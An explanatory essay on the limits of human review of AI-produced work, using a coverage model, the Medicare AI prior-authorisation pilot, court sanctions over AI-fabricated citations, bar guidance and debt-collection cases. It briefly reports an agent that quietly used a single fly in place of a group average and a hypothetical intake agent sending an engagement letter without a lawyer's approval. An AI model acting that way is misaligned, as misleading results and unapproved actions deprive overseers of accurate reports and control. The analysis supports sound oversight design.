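# How much delegated work a human overseer can check when AI agents do it

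## What does it take to check delegated work?

Overseeing delegated work means that the person responsible for a task checks what someone or something else did to complete it. The professions depend on this. A law partner, for example, signs a brief that junior lawyers drafted, and a senior physician countersigns a trainee's notes. Companies and public bodies now hand similar work to AI systems, which can draft, file, approve and refuse far faster than people can read. The usual safeguard is a person "in the loop" who reviews the results. Whether that person can review them properly depends on how much work arrives, how long each check takes and how many of the faults it finds.

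Medicare, the US federal health insurance programme for people over 65 and some younger people with disabilities, is running a six-year pilot in six states that uses AI to review requests for 15 kinds of treatment. According to *AI is now deciding who gets healthcare in 6 US states* (Knowles, 2026), the doctor uploads the reasons for a treatment, a private company's AI approves or denies it, and a human clinician at the company must review every denial by hand. Keith Magnuson, an 83-year-old in Seattle with a painful back condition, was denied a steroid injection three times and learned only at the third denial that AI had made the decision. Under the pilot's rules, a clinician should have reviewed each denial, but Magnuson was left doubting that a person was involved at all.

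Suppose that one of these clinicians receives 400 denials a day, each with a file of notes and scans. The clinician is the *overseer*, the person who must check delegated work and answers for it. Each approval is a *sign-off*, meaning that the overseer vouches, by signature or otherwise, for work that someone or something else did. The *review ratio* is the number of workers, cases or outputs that one overseer covers in a stated time, here 400 denials a day. *Outnumbered* (Lazzaro, 2026) reports that the software company ClickUp has three AI agents for every human, but this headcount doesn't measure how much each person must review, because three agents might produce six documents a day or six thousand.

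An *AI agent* is an AI system that carries out a task of many steps and takes actions itself. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a framework written for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) define an agent as a system that repeatedly plans a next step, acts through its software tools and observes the outcome. A program that scores a form once and stops is not an agent by that definition, and some of the software used in insurance decisions is of this simpler kind. Overseers face much the same difficulty with both, except that an agent makes many choices before it delivers anything, and any of them may need checking.

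*Rubber-stamping* means approving work without an examination that could have led to its rejection. A long run of approvals does not prove rubber-stamping, because an overseer who approves 400 outputs out of 400 may have read each one closely and found them all sound.

Garfield, a debt-recovery service in England, shows two ways of overseeing the same system. In 2025 the Solicitors Regulation Authority, which regulates law firms there, authorised it as the first firm whose service comes solely from an AI litigation assistant. According to Legal Futures' *SRA authorises first AI-only law firm*, Garfield's founder, the litigator Philip Young, began by monitoring every document the system generated. That is close to *item-level review*, which means examining each piece of work before it takes effect. Once confident of the results, Young planned to move to "risk-based sampling". Such sampling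 is part of *process-level supervision*, which means controlling the training, rules, tests and audits that produce the work, without examining each piece.

The lawyers remain just as responsible when they read less, because named solicitors answer for all of the system's outputs, according to Irish Legal News' *England*. The law firm Slaughter and May puts Garfield's volume at more than 600 claims in just over a year, or under two a day. A careful founder could still read nearly everything at that rate, but nobody could at a few hundred a day. For that situation, researchers have proposed *scalable oversight*, a set of methods meant to keep human supervision of AI effective as its work outgrows what people can check unaided. One such method is to have one AI system look for flaws in another's work.

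### What a real check needs

Assigning a person to check work is easier than making sure they can do it. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) point out that governance frameworks call for overseers to understand a system's limits, interpret its outputs and intervene, but barely address whether anyone can realistically do this at each decision. In *The Oversight Fallacy*, Passi and Singh draw on fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory to divide effective oversight into knowledge of the system, observation of what it does, control over it and timely intervention. They add that organisations should assign oversight only along with the time, training, authority and expertise to carry it out. Someone signing off on finished work therefore needs time, access to the underlying evidence, competence and the power to reject the work.

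Time is the most obvious of these and the easiest to underestimate, because a count of items doesn't show how much each one contains. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) gives the example of one patent application with three claims and ten pages of specification, and another with fifty claims, 120 pages and eighty cited references. Agents make the problem worse by leaving long records. Passi and Singh describe a test in which Magentic-One, a system of five cooperating agents, was asked which two cities where US presidents were born lie farthest apart from west to east. The agents exchanged 90 messages, and the log ran to 7,230 words. An overseer reading at a normal pace of 240 words a minute would need half an hour to read it.

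An overseer can sometimes skip the log and check only the answer, but this can miss a faulty method. In an example from Passi and Singh, researchers asked an agent to compare the movement of fruit flies with a light on and with it off, averaging over all the flies. The agent's figures fell within the accepted tolerance. The researchers discovered only when they went back over its steps that it had used a single fly to stand in for the whole group, and that this fly happened to move at close to the average speed. A clinician who sees only an AI system's summary of a patient's file has no way to notice this kind of substitution. Asking the agent to explain itself is a poor replacement for the log, since such explanations are often incomplete or wrong in ways that are hard to detect.

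Checking work competently means knowing which evidence would expose a fault, and people can easily mistake activity for competence. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people oversaw an agent as it worked. They ran tests and inspected outputs, but never produced the evidence that would have revealed a silent defect. Their confidence stayed level from task to task, while their success at finding defects varied widely.

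Reviewers need the practical means to reject work as well as the formal power. Reid and colleagues want them to be able to stop an agent, pause a workflow, revoke the agent's access to tools and roll back actions it has prepared. Without such powers, a reviewer can do little but approve. For the Medicare clinician, the equivalent would be the authority to overturn a denial before the patient's appointment.

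### How far six hours of reviewing go

Of these requirements, time is the one that allows a simple calculation. Let $V$ be the number of outputs a day, $t$ the minutes that one proper check takes, and $H$ the minutes that the overseer has for reviewing. The overseer can check $H/t$ outputs. *Coverage*, the share of all outputs that the overseer examines, is therefore

$$c = \min\left(1, \frac{H}{Vt}\right).$$

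Now let $p$ be the share of outputs that contain an error, so that the day's work contains $Vp$ errors on average. If the overseer picks items at random, a share $c$ of those errors lands in the checked pile. The overseer detects a share $s$ of them, the *catch rate*. The expected number of errors that get through is

$$Vp(1 - cs).$$

If the clinician reviews for six hours a day ($H = 360$ minutes) and spends six minutes on each file, they can check 60 of the 400 denials, which is 15% coverage. If the AI system is wrong 2% of the time, eight of those 400 denials are wrong on an average day. With a catch rate of 80%, the clinician finds about one of them, and the other seven go out with a signature. Checking every denial at the same pace would take 40 hours a day, or seven clinicians, and they would still miss between one and two errors a day on average.

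Once coverage drops below 100%, the number of errors caught is $Hps/t$, which does not depend on $V$. The clinician catches about one error a day whether 400 denials arrive or 4,000, and every other error reaches a patient. Commercial pressure pushes $V$ up. Lotus Health, a US company whose physicians review care that AI has prepared, advertises that its model makes doctors ten times more productive, according to Health Tech World's *Lotus Health raises US$35m Series A*. The company attributes this to the removal of administrative work. But unless administration previously took up nine tenths of a doctor's day, ten times as many patients must also mean less time for each.

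A slightly more accurate system does not necessarily fix this. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a comparison of two systems whose unaided accuracy differed by 0.3 percentage points. To reach 76% reliability, one needed human review 39.2% of the time and the other 29.6%. If those rates held for 400 outputs a day, the systems would need about 157 and 118 reviews, and the clinician can manage 60.

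The overseer could instead skim all 400 files in the same six hours, spending 54 seconds on each. If the catch rate stayed at 80%, missed errors would fall from seven to fewer than two. Skimming every file would catch as many errors as checking only some of them carefully if the catch rate for skimming were $cs$, which is 12% here.

| Arrangement | Time per file | Coverage | Catch rate | Errors missed per day |
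|---|---|---|---|---|
| One clinician checks 60 of 400 | 6 min | 15% | 80% | 7.0 of 8 |
| One clinician checks 60 of 800 | 6 min | 7.5% | 80% | 15.0 of 16 |
| Seven clinicians check all 400 | 6 min | 100% | 80% | 1.6 of 8 |
| One clinician skims all 400, haste costs nothing | 54 s | 100% | 80% | 1.6 of 8 |
| One clinician skims all 400, catch rate collapses | 54 s | 100% | 12% | 7.0 of 8 |
| One clinician skims all 400, catch rate nearly vanishes | 54 s | 100% | 5% | 7.6 of 8 |

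Skimming would easily catch more than twelve per cent of some kinds of error. An overseer can see at a glance that a denial was issued in the wrong patient's name. To notice that a denial ignores a scan from last year, the overseer has to open the scan, so the catch rate for errors of that sort at 54 seconds a file is probably close to zero, however diligent the reader. Skimming also makes the overseer's signature weaker evidence of review, because all 400 files look reviewed, whereas after sixty careful checks everyone can know that 340 went unread.

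The catch rate may also fall because there is so much to review. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) compares two safeguards on a coding agent, one that refers five actions a day to a human reviewer and one that refers five hundred. The second could be less safe because the reviewer tires as the requests accumulate. In Turan's simulation, the safest policy refers only some actions to the reviewer, but this result depends on an assumed fatigue curve, not on measurements of people.

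Real figures are harder to interpret than the table suggests. Applied Radiology's *AI-Generated Radiology Reports Show Promise in Reducing Reading Times* describes a study in which AI drafts cut radiologists' reading time by 25%. The share of drafts they approved without edits rose from 54.6% at the start to 60.2% by the end. The radiologists may have grown more familiar with a good tool, or they may have read the drafts less carefully. We would need a count of missed errors to tell which.

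An extreme case of alleged skimming involves PxDx, an older algorithm rather than an AI agent, which the US insurer Cigna used to compare medical procedures with diagnoses. Axios' *AI lawsuits spread to health* (2023) describes a lawsuit alleging that Cigna used PxDx to refuse some 300,000 claims in two months, at an average of 1.2 seconds each, and that one medical director rejected 60,000 in a single month. At that average, 60,000 rejections would take 20 hours. Coverage was complete on paper, but a coverage figure means little without a catch rate. Cigna disputes this account, and a spokesperson quoted in Becker's *Cigna sued following ProPublica report on unreviewed batches of denied claims* called PxDx "a simple tool to accelerate physician payments". A federal judge let part of the case go ahead in March 2025 but, as Courthouse News explains, did not decide its merits.

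If reviewers' hours are fixed and rushing makes their checks worse, the remaining option is to limit how much work they receive. *Flow-by-Flow* argues for such a limit because review becomes nominal once volume persistently exceeds capacity. Reid and colleagues similarly propose a maximum load for each reviewer. Whenever the load exceeds it, the organisation would slow the agents, pause the less important ones or add reviewers.

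### Why law and medicine are useful comparisons

Law and medicine faced a version of this problem long before AI. Both let one licensed person vouch for the work of many, and the record of how this worked includes court rulings on what a signature commits the signer to, limits on how many people one professional may supervise, and studies of how staffing changes affect patients. Work in these fields also resembles the agent work that is harder to check. A computer can test much of the code an agent writes, but Reid and colleagues note that verifying legal work takes a qualified practitioner's assessment.

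Both professions are already applying their old ideas of responsibility to AI. In *Why doctors should be at the heart of AI clinical workflows*, Lubell (2026) writes for the American Medical Association's news service that the doctor should be "captain of the AI ship". Two physicians, Parsons and Rodman, accept that AI increasingly matches or surpasses doctors at diagnosis, but argue that clinicians must stay accountable for treatment because AI cannot accept risk or own an outcome, as summarised in UVA Research News' *The Crucial Responsibilities Doctors Must Never Offshore to AI* (2026). Their argument about who should answer for a decision applies equally to a clinician with four cases a day and to one with 400, so it cannot show that the second clinician is really reviewing the cases.

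The comparison has limits. Reid and colleagues list several ways in which agents differ from a human workforce: they act at machine speed, the threat of dismissal or liability does not deter them, and many copies of one agent can share a single flaw. A shared flaw can concentrate errors. An average error rate of 2% could mean eight unrelated mistakes every day, as one might expect from a large staff of junior colleagues, or one fault that spoils all 400 outputs one day in fifty. On that day, sixty careful checks would almost certainly expose the fault if the clinician can recognise it, and the outcome would then depend on whether the clinician has the power to halt the other 340.

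## What must a lawyer do before signing work that others prepared?

US lawyers are responsible for other people's work under two separate duties, which require very different amounts of checking. A lawyer who signs a court filing vouches for that document. A lawyer who manages or supervises others must make reasonable efforts to see that they follow the profession's rules, which can mean setting procedures and looking into problems without reading everything. So a partner whose team files thirty briefs a month might supervise the team properly while reading only some of the briefs, but should not sign one without reading it.

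In federal courts, the signer's duty comes from Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure. A lawyer who signs or files a paper certifies that, to the best of their knowledge after "an inquiry reasonable under the circumstances", its legal arguments rest on existing law or on a serious case for changing it. The Supreme Court held in *Business Guides v. Chromatic* (1991) that signing certifies that the signer has read the document and inquired into both the facts and the law. It had already treated this duty as *non-delegable* in *Pavelic & LeFlore v. Marvel* (1989), meaning that the duty stays with the signer even when someone else does the work. Courts ask what a reasonable lawyer would have done, so an honest belief that a colleague had checked the brief is generally no defence. However, some appeals courts look for something closer to bad faith when a judge raises the matter unprompted.

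The supervisor's duty comes from each state's professional conduct rules, most of which follow the American Bar Association (ABA) Model Rules. Rule 5.1 covers the supervision of other lawyers, and Rule 5.3 covers paralegals, contractors and other non-lawyers. Under California's version of Rule 5.1, a firm's managers must make reasonable efforts to have measures in place that give "reasonable assurance" of compliance, and a direct supervisor must make reasonable efforts to ensure that each supervised lawyer complies. A supervisor who makes no such effort breaks the rule even without knowing of any misconduct. Malpractice law determines whether the supervisor must also compensate a client.

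Rule 11 requires item-level review because the lawyer certifies each paper separately. The committee that revised the rule in 1983 said that how much inquiry is reasonable depends on circumstances such as the time available and reliance on another lawyer, but the signer must still make some inquiry. Rules 5.1 and 5.3 accept process-level supervision, so a firm can, for example, train its staff, require someone other than the drafter to open every cited case, and audit a few briefs each month.

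### The supervisor in *Hill v. Workday*

In April 2026 the US District Court for the Northern District of California brought the two duties much closer together. Its *Order re* (2026) concerned Lenden Webb, whose small firm had represented Anthony Hill in a lawsuit against his former employer, the software company Workday. In July 2025 the two sides filed a joint letter about a dispute over discovery, the stage at which parties exchange evidence. Katherine Cervantes, a lawyer at Webb's firm, signed for Hill, and Webb's name appeared with hers in the signature block. Hill's part of the letter cited a nonexistent case and misrepresented the judge's decision in a real one.

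The court ordered Hill's lawyers to explain themselves. Cervantes responded the same day and came to a hearing in August, but Webb did not respond until October, after two more orders. He said he had thought the original order was not directed at him, because he had not researched or drafted the letter. At a hearing in November he admitted that he had not read it, checked it or supervised Cervantes' use of the AI tool that led to the errors. He had trained her and had worked with her for seven years. The firm used CoCounsel, an AI tool from the legal database Westlaw, and Webb recalled a sales representative telling him there was "no way" it could invent material. He had also read the vendor's disclaimer about the tool's accuracy.

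Rule 11 did not apply because Rule 11(d) exempts discovery motions. Its drafters expected Rules 26 and 37, which govern discovery, to deal with misconduct there. But judges cannot use those rules to punish false statements of law, as an Alabama judge had pointed out in *Johnson v. Dunn* (2025), calling the gap an apparently "unintended anomaly". The California court instead used its inherent power to discipline lawyers and its local rules, which require lawyers to follow the state's professional conduct rules. It therefore judged Webb largely on his duty to supervise.

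The court wrote that a supervising lawyer should, at a minimum, "read and understand the content of all pleadings and check citations". It accepted that delegation is often appropriate, and it gave Webb credit for training his staff and buying citation-checking software. But it was still concerned that he had described no procedure for personally checking the citations in briefs filed under his name. It fined him $1,001, barred his firm from paying the fine for him, and ordered him to circulate the ruling within the firm and take four hours of classes, half of them on supervising junior staff.

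Other courts need not follow a trial court's order, and Webb's name was on the letter, so a manager whose name appears nowhere might face a lower standard. Taken literally, though, the minimum limits how large a team one lawyer can supervise. If a brief cites 30 authorities, and opening each one and reading the relevant passage takes four minutes, checking the brief takes two hours. A supervisor with six hours a day for reviewing can then check three briefs a day. Being too busy is unlikely to work as an excuse. The order cites an Indiana case in which the court sanctioned a lawyer who said he had lacked the time to review a paralegal's draft carefully.

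### Eight signers, no checked citations

More signatures on a document do not necessarily mean more checks. In *Wadsworth v. Walmart*, three lawyers signed motions citing nine cases, eight of which did not exist. The US District Court for the District of Wyoming's *Order on Sanctions and Other Disciplinary Action* (2025) traces the fake cases to Rudwin Ayala, who uploaded his draft to his firm's AI platform and asked it to "add more case law". His supervisor, T. Michael Morgan, and the local counsel, Taly Goody, apparently never received a copy to review, yet the motions carried their electronic signatures. The court held that they could not rely on Ayala's experience, because making no inquiry is never reasonable. It added that the question might have been closer if they had made some inquiry.

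Morgan and Goody had a fair chance of noticing something odd just by skimming the citations, without opening the cases. The invented citations lacked page references and gave only a year, whereas a citation copied from a legal database would show the full date.

The errors in *Lexos Media v. Overstock*, a patent case in the US District Court for the District of Kansas, were harder to see. Sandeep Seth, a patent lawyer with over thirty years' experience, asked ChatGPT to take the role of a judge and write an order rejecting the other side's motion, with supporting cases. He put the results into a brief without checking them. *Memorandum and Order* (2026), the court's ruling, lists eleven defects in the brief, including a nonexistent case and several invented quotations from real ones. The brief also relied on a real decision, *Liquid Dynamics*, for a principle that the decision contradicts.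 David Cooper, the local counsel, received the drafts on the day they were due and read them in full, but nothing in the citations drew his attention. Even a careful reading of the drafts could not reveal these faults; he would have had to look up the cited decisions.

Errors like these may be becoming more typical. The US Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit (2026) fined a lawyer $2,500 over an unverified AI-drafted brief. *A Ceaseless Struggle* (Calvert, 2026) reports that the court observed in the same case that the problem now often involves false quotations attributed to real cases. A lawyer who only confirms that each cited case exists will miss such quotations.

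All five signers in *Lexos* broke Rule 11, but the court based each penalty on what that signer had done. The sanctions totaled $12,000 (Mealey's, *Judge Hits Lawyers With $12,000 In Sanctions For AI Errors*, 2026), which leaves $1,000 for Cooper after the other three fines.

| Case | Lawyer | What the lawyer did | Fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Wadsworth* | Ayala | Drafted with AI, verified nothing | $3,000 |
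| *Wadsworth* | Morgan (supervisor), Goody (local counsel) | Signed without reading | $1,000 each |
| *Lexos* | Seth | Drafted with ChatGPT, verified nothing | $5,000 |
| *Lexos* | Joe (lead lawyer), Kula (senior colleague) | Signed without reading | $3,000 each |
| *Lexos* | Cooper (local counsel) | Read everything, checked no citations | $1,000 |
| *Lexos* | Doell (junior lawyer) | Made minor edits to Seth's draft | None |
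| *Hill* | Webb (supervisor) | Let his name appear without reading | $1,001 |

Michael Doell, the junior lawyer, escaped a fine because his superiors had put him in an "untenable position". They expected him to add exhibit numbers and fix typing errors, not to question the legal research of a far more senior lawyer. Although he was too junior to reject the work, his signature carried the same certification as everyone else's.

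Christopher Joe and Kenneth Kula pointed out that their firm banned the use of AI. This did not persuade the US District Court for the District of Kansas, because the firm had no system for verifying citations and the ban did not apply to Seth, who worked elsewhere. A better process might not have protected them. In *Johnson v. Dunn*, a large firm had both training and AI policies, but the judge still removed its lawyers from the case, including a practice group leader who had not checked the citations in motions bearing his name. The Kansas court remarked that Joe and Kula could have avoided the risk simply by not signing.

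Nobody knows how often lawyers file such material. By November 2025 the lawyer and researcher Damien Charlotin had documented 509 court cases dealing with AI-fabricated citations, according to a *New York Times* article that the Kansas court cites. The total must be well above that by now, as courts have kept finding new examples, and in April 2026 the elite firm Sullivan & Cromwell apologised to a judge for one. The count includes only fabrications that somebody noticed, and there is no matching count of filings in which lawyers used AI, so we can't use it to work out what share of those filings went unchecked.

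A lawyer can also face consequences after the fine. According to Calvert, a Massachusetts judge refused in May 2026 to let Morgan appear in a case there, citing his conduct in *Wadsworth* and finding no sign that he had learned from it.

### How closely must lawyers check AI output?

Much of what AI produces for lawyers never reaches a court, so Rule 11 does not cover it, but the ABA's Formal Opinion 512 (2024) does. Lawyers must review anything they submit to a court, including the citations. For other work, how much they must verify depends on the tool and the task. A tool designed for legal practice, or a narrow task such as generating ideas, may need less checking, especially if the lawyer has good experience with the tool. The ABA in effect accepts process-level supervision for work such as using AI to summarise a large set of long contracts. Under the opinion, a lawyer who first reads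 some of the contracts and finds that the AI summarised them accurately may not have to read the rest.

The Oregon State Bar's *Chatbots and AI Agent Communications* (2026) covers AI agents that talk to potential clients on a law firm's website. It applies Rule 5.3, but NWSidebar's *New Oregon State Bar Opinion on Using AI Agents for Client Intake* explains that the lawyer supervises the service provider rather than treating the agent itself as an assistant. The lawyer therefore checks the vendor's references, credentials and security policies. The lawyer should also review all of the chatbot's communications to correct any misstatements promptly, which means reading them after the client has.

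Some of an agent's actions need a lawyer's review before they happen. The Oregon bar gives the hypothetical example of an agent that aims to turn a visitor into a client and sends an engagement letter without consulting anyone. In Oregon, a client's reasonable belief that a lawyer-client relationship exists can be enough to create one, so the firm might acquire a client before any lawyer has seen the letter. The bar therefore considers it prudent to require a lawyer's approval for an agent's autonomous actions.

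The State Bar of California goes further in its *Practical Guidance for the Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which covers agents at the request of the state's Supreme Court. It makes lawyers responsible for "reviewing and approving all outputs, decisions, advice, and filings". They must not let an agent file documents or communicate with a court by itself, and the more autonomy they give it, the more closely they must oversee it. The bar derives the duty to supervise agents from the lawyer's duty of competence, so it doesn't need to decide whether an agent is an assistant. Alabama's bar has also applied existing duties to agents without creating new ones, according to National Law Review's *Alabama State Bar Issues AI Ethics Guidance for Lawyers* (2026).

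How much work California's standard creates depends on what counts as an output. An agent's finished memo clearly counts, but it is less clear whether the intermediate steps do, which in the Magentic-One example ran to 90 messages for one question. Elsewhere in the guidance, the bar refers to outputs "used in providing legal services", which suggests that a discarded search or draft might not count. *New guidance, proposed rule changes on generative AI in legal practice* (Dent, 2026) describes a similar limit in a proposed comment to California's competence rule, which would require independent review of any output a lawyer uses in connection with representing a client.

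National Law Review's *American Bar Association and Mississippi Bar Are Giving Lawyers Flawed AI Guidance* (2026) criticises the ABA's looser standard, arguing that a lawyer's past experience with a tool is a poor reason to check it less, because vendors keep changing their products. The ABA itself calls these tools "a rapidly moving target" and cites a Stanford study in which leading legal research tools hallucinated between 17% and 33% of the time. Those products date from 2024 or earlier, so the figures are weak evidence about current ones. But the cases support the article's concern, since fake citations appeared even though Ayala's platform belonged to a law firm and Webb's firm used a product built for lawyers. The article also criticises the contract example, because the ABA does not address how much is at stake, whether the test sample is representative, or what happens if the tool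 changes between the test and the real job.

A defender of the ABA could reply that no lawyer could meet a duty to check everything when the volume is high. Suppose a client has 3,000 contracts and each takes half an hour to read. The lawyer has to read a contract to be sure an AI summary has left nothing out, and reading them all would take 1,500 hours, or 250 six-hour days. The AI would then save almost no time. Few clients would pay for both the AI summaries and a full reading, and lawyers who can't comply with a rule may get used to signing without reading.

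This reply is convincing for contract summaries but much weaker for court citations, because a lawyer can check every citation in a brief in an afternoon, and one fake can mislead a judge. The critics are also less absolute than they first appear. The article ends by recommending verification "according to risk" and would allow testing on a subset for first-pass review.

California's legislature made a similar distinction in a law that the governor signed on September 30, 2026, after what the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis, *SB 574* (2026), calls "a steady stream of cases". The law, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 574* (2026), prohibits court filings from containing any citation that a responsible attorney "has not personally verified". For AI output in general, it requires lawyers only to take "reasonable steps" to verify accuracy.

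The citation rule leaves two gaps. First, it exempts discovery motions, as Rule 11 does, so a letter like the one in *Hill* would probably fall under the "reasonable steps" standard if it were filed in a California state court. Second, when several lawyers sign, as in *Lexos*, it is unclear whether one lawyer's check is enough for all of them.

### Caseload limits for public defenders

Rule 11 doesn't limit how many filings a lawyer may sign in a day, and Rules 5.1 and 5.3 don't limit how many people one partner may supervise. The closest thing to a general limit is an official comment to Model Rule 1.3, under which lawyers must control their workload so that they can handle each matter competently.

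The main exception concerns public defenders, whom governments pay to represent people who cannot afford a lawyer. In 1973 the National Advisory Commission on Criminal Justice Standards and Goals, funded by the US government, recommended that a defender handle no more than 150 felonies a year, or 400 misdemeanours, 200 juvenile cases, 200 mental health cases or 25 appeals. These limits were the usual reference point for decades, although under them a murder and a minor felony theft counted as the same amount of work.

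Pace, Brink and colleagues (2023) proposed replacements in the *National Public Defense Workload Study*. They reviewed 17 earlier state studies and asked 33 experienced criminal defence lawyers to agree, over several rounds, on how many hours each type of case needs. Dividing a working year of 2,080 hours by those figures gives the maximum caseload. This is the same $H/t$ calculation as for the clinician, with the panel's agreed hours as $t$.

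| Type of case | 1973 limit per year | 2023 hours per case | 2023 limit per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Murder | 150 (all felonies) | 248 | 8 |
| Mid-level felony | 150 (all felonies) | 57 | 36 |
| Low-level felony | 150 (all felonies) | 35 | 59 |
| More serious misdemeanour | 400 (all misdemeanours) | 22.3 | 93 |
| Minor misdemeanour | 400 (all misdemeanours) | 13.8 | 150 |

Over the same working year, the 1973 limit allows an average of about 14 hours per felony, which is the time the 2023 panel thought a minor misdemeanour needed. The panel's figures are judgements about what a good defence requires. They do not measure how many mistakes defenders make at each caseload, so we cannot use them to work out how much harm the older limit did.

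Both sets of limits are recommendations, and many defenders exceed them. In Formal Opinion 06-441 (2006), the ABA set no numerical limit but said that a defender whose workload rules out competent representation must not take new cases, and that supervisors must act when the lawyers under them have too much work. The ABA thus treated workload as part of the duty to supervise, a point that the guidance on AI largely leaves out.

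These caseloads also measure work that lawyers do themselves, and checking someone else's work should usually take less time. In 1976, the National Study Commission on Defense Services recommended that defender offices have one full-time supervisor for every ten staff lawyers. If each of the ten handled 150 felonies a year, the supervisor would have 1,500 cases and about 83 minutes for each. At the 2023 limit for low-level felonies, the supervisor would have 590 cases and about three and a half hours for each. Either would be enough time to discuss a case and read its main documents, but a supervisor who also had to check every citation in every filing could easily run out of time.

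## When has a review been found too thin to count?

A supervisor who runs out of time can still sign off on work without checking it properly. US courts have ruled on how little review is too little mostly in debt collection cases, where a few lawyers sign thousands of letters and lawsuits, and a signature without enough review can count as a false statement under federal law.

That law, the Fair Debt Collection Practices Act (FDCPA), bans misleading statements in debt collection, including any false implication that a message comes from an attorney. Courts have derived from it a doctrine of *meaningful attorney involvement*. A lawyer's name on a collection letter implies that a lawyer has considered the case, so the letter is misleading if no lawyer has, even if the debtor owes the full amount. Courts judge whether a letter is misleading from the viewpoint of the "least sophisticated" consumer,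 who is trusting and uninformed but can still draw basic conclusions.

In *Daniel Bock, Jr. v. Pressler and Pressler, LLP* (2014), federal judge Kevin McNulty describes how the doctrine grew. In *Clomon v. Jackson* (1993), a debt collector was sending about a million letters a year for one magazine publisher, each with a copy of the signature of the collector's lawyer. The letter in dispute demanded $9.42. The lawyer had approved the form and the procedure for producing the letters, but had not looked at the debtors' files. An appeals court held that the signature implied he had formed an opinion about the particular debtor's case, and that approving the process did not make this true. In *Avila v. Rubin* (1996), another appeals court explained that this matters because a debtor who gets a lawyer's letter knows the stakes have risen.

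A quick look at each file did not help much either. In *Nielsen v. Dickerson* (2002), the lawyer had checked the data for nearly every account for gaps and errors, perhaps spending a few seconds on each. The court called this a "veneer" of compliance.

### Four seconds for Daniel Bock

Midland Funding bought Bock's unpaid credit card debt from the bank. It sent its law firm, Pressler and Pressler in New Jersey, an electronic record with Bock's name, address, balance of $8,021.57 and other basic data. Employees who were not lawyers checked that the record was complete. Software screened out debtors who had died, had gone bankrupt or had no verifiable address, and the firm sent Bock a form letter. After 35 days without an answer, two more teams of non-lawyers checked, among other things, that the deadline for suing had not passed and that the firm had the right county. They then filled in a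 one-page complaint, the document that starts a lawsuit.

Ralph Gulko, the only lawyer involved, saw the complaint on one screen and a summary of the data on another. If the two matched and no warning appeared, he typed "GD", for "good", which added his signature and sent the complaint for filing. Computer records show that he had Bock's file open for four seconds. He reviewed 673 complaints that day and rejected ten. On an average day he reviewed 300 to 400.

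Four seconds may not have been typical, since an eight-hour day would allow about 43 seconds for each of 673 complaints. But more time at the same two screens would have achieved little, because nobody at the firm had seen Bock's agreement with the bank or the document transferring the debt to Midland, although the complaint's first claim was that Midland now owned the account. Gulko rejected ten complaints, so his check could catch some errors, but without those documents it had effectively no chance of catching a complaint about a debt Midland didn't own.

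McNulty had no objection to the automation, writing that the FDCPA "does not mandate drudgery". What he found missing was a lawyer's judgement. He held that a signed complaint is misleading unless the signer has done two things:

1. drafted the complaint or carefully reviewed it;
2. made a reasonable inquiry, enough to believe in good faith that the facts and the law support it.

McNulty took this standard from Rule 11 and its New Jersey counterpart. Gulko had done neither. The firm argued that its allegations against Bock were true, but McNulty called this a "red herring" because the false statement was about the lawyer's involvement, not the debt. The earlier checks by staff and software didn't count as a substitute, and they mostly covered basic data. McNulty allowed that the four seconds might have mattered less if Gulko had learned what the agreement and the transfer said in some other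 way. For instance, a lawyer who had already studied a bank's standard contract might reasonably need less time on each account that uses it.

The firm appealed. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a federal agency, filed a brief supporting Bock, and insideARM's *CFPB Files Amicus Brief in FDCPA Case* quotes the agency's view that "under any conceivable standard, four seconds is not enough". The appeals court never ruled on whether four seconds was enough. While the appeal was pending, the Supreme Court held in *Spokeo v. Robins* (2016) that breaking a statute does not automatically cause the concrete harm that a federal lawsuit requires. The appeals court therefore cancelled the judgment and told McNulty to decide whether Bock had suffered such harm.

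Pressler argued that Bock had suffered no concrete harm. Bock did not deny owing the money, and if the legal work was poor, the victim was the client who had paid for it. McNulty (2017), in *Daniel Bock, Jr. v. Pressler & Pressler, LLP*, rejected this argument. He reasoned that although debtors have no right to a lawyer's review, they do have a right to the truth about whether one took place. Debtors who wrongly believe that a lawyer has found the claim sound may hire a lawyer in response or accept a bad settlement. He restored the judgment, which was worth $1,000 to Bock. His reasoning may be harder to defend today, because the Supreme Court took a stricter view of concrete harm in *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021).

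### One lawyer and 138,000 lawsuits

The CFPB brought its own case in 2014 against Frederick J. Hanna & Associates, a Georgia law firm with 8 to 16 lawyers and hundreds of other staff. The agency alleged that one lawyer had signed about 138,000 collection suits in 2009 and 2010, according to the summary in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Georgia's *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau v. Frederick J. Hanna & Associates, P.C.* (2015). The firm sued about 162,000 people in Georgia in those years, so this lawyer would have signed about 85% of the suits.

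That comes to about 1,300 suits a week. The court wrote that a lawyer who did nothing else for eight hours a day, five days a week, would have "less than a minute" for each. The correct figure is about 1.8 minutes, since 40 hours is 2,400 minutes. The CFPB also alleged that the firm expected its lawyers to spend no more than a minute on each suit, checking spelling and grammar. At that pace, a week's suits would have taken about 22 hours. The number of suits therefore limits the average time the lawyer could have spent on each, but it doesn't show how much time the lawyer actually spent.

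In its *Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2014), Frederick J. Hanna & Associates argued that the CFPB had not accused the paralegals of doing their work badly or identified a single suit that lacked support. An organisation with a reliable AI system could make the same argument. The court answered, much as McNulty had, that a debtor would take the signature to mean that a lawyer had found the claim valid. The court took this view even though, under Georgia's rules, a signature on a court paper certifies only that the lawyer has read it and is not filing it to cause delay. The judge acknowledged that skimming might count as reading.

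There was some reason to doubt the suits themselves. The CFPB said the firm had dropped more than 40,000 suits in Georgia between 2009 and 2014, and believed the firm often did so because it could not prove its claims. But the court noted that the CFPB's complaint gave no reason for the dismissals, so the figure does not show how many suits were unfounded.

No court ever tested these allegations at trial. The 2015 ruling decided only that, if true, they could amount to a violation, and the parties settled in January 2016. The firm neither admitted nor denied the claims and agreed to pay $3.1 million. Under the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Georgia's *Stipulated Final Judgment and Order* (2016), it could no longer sue unless it held:

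- original account records showing the debtor's name, part of the account number, the amount claimed and, in a contract case, the contract terms;
- for debts that a client had bought, a dated list of previous owners and authenticated copies of each sale document;
- evidence that the debtor had opened or used the account.

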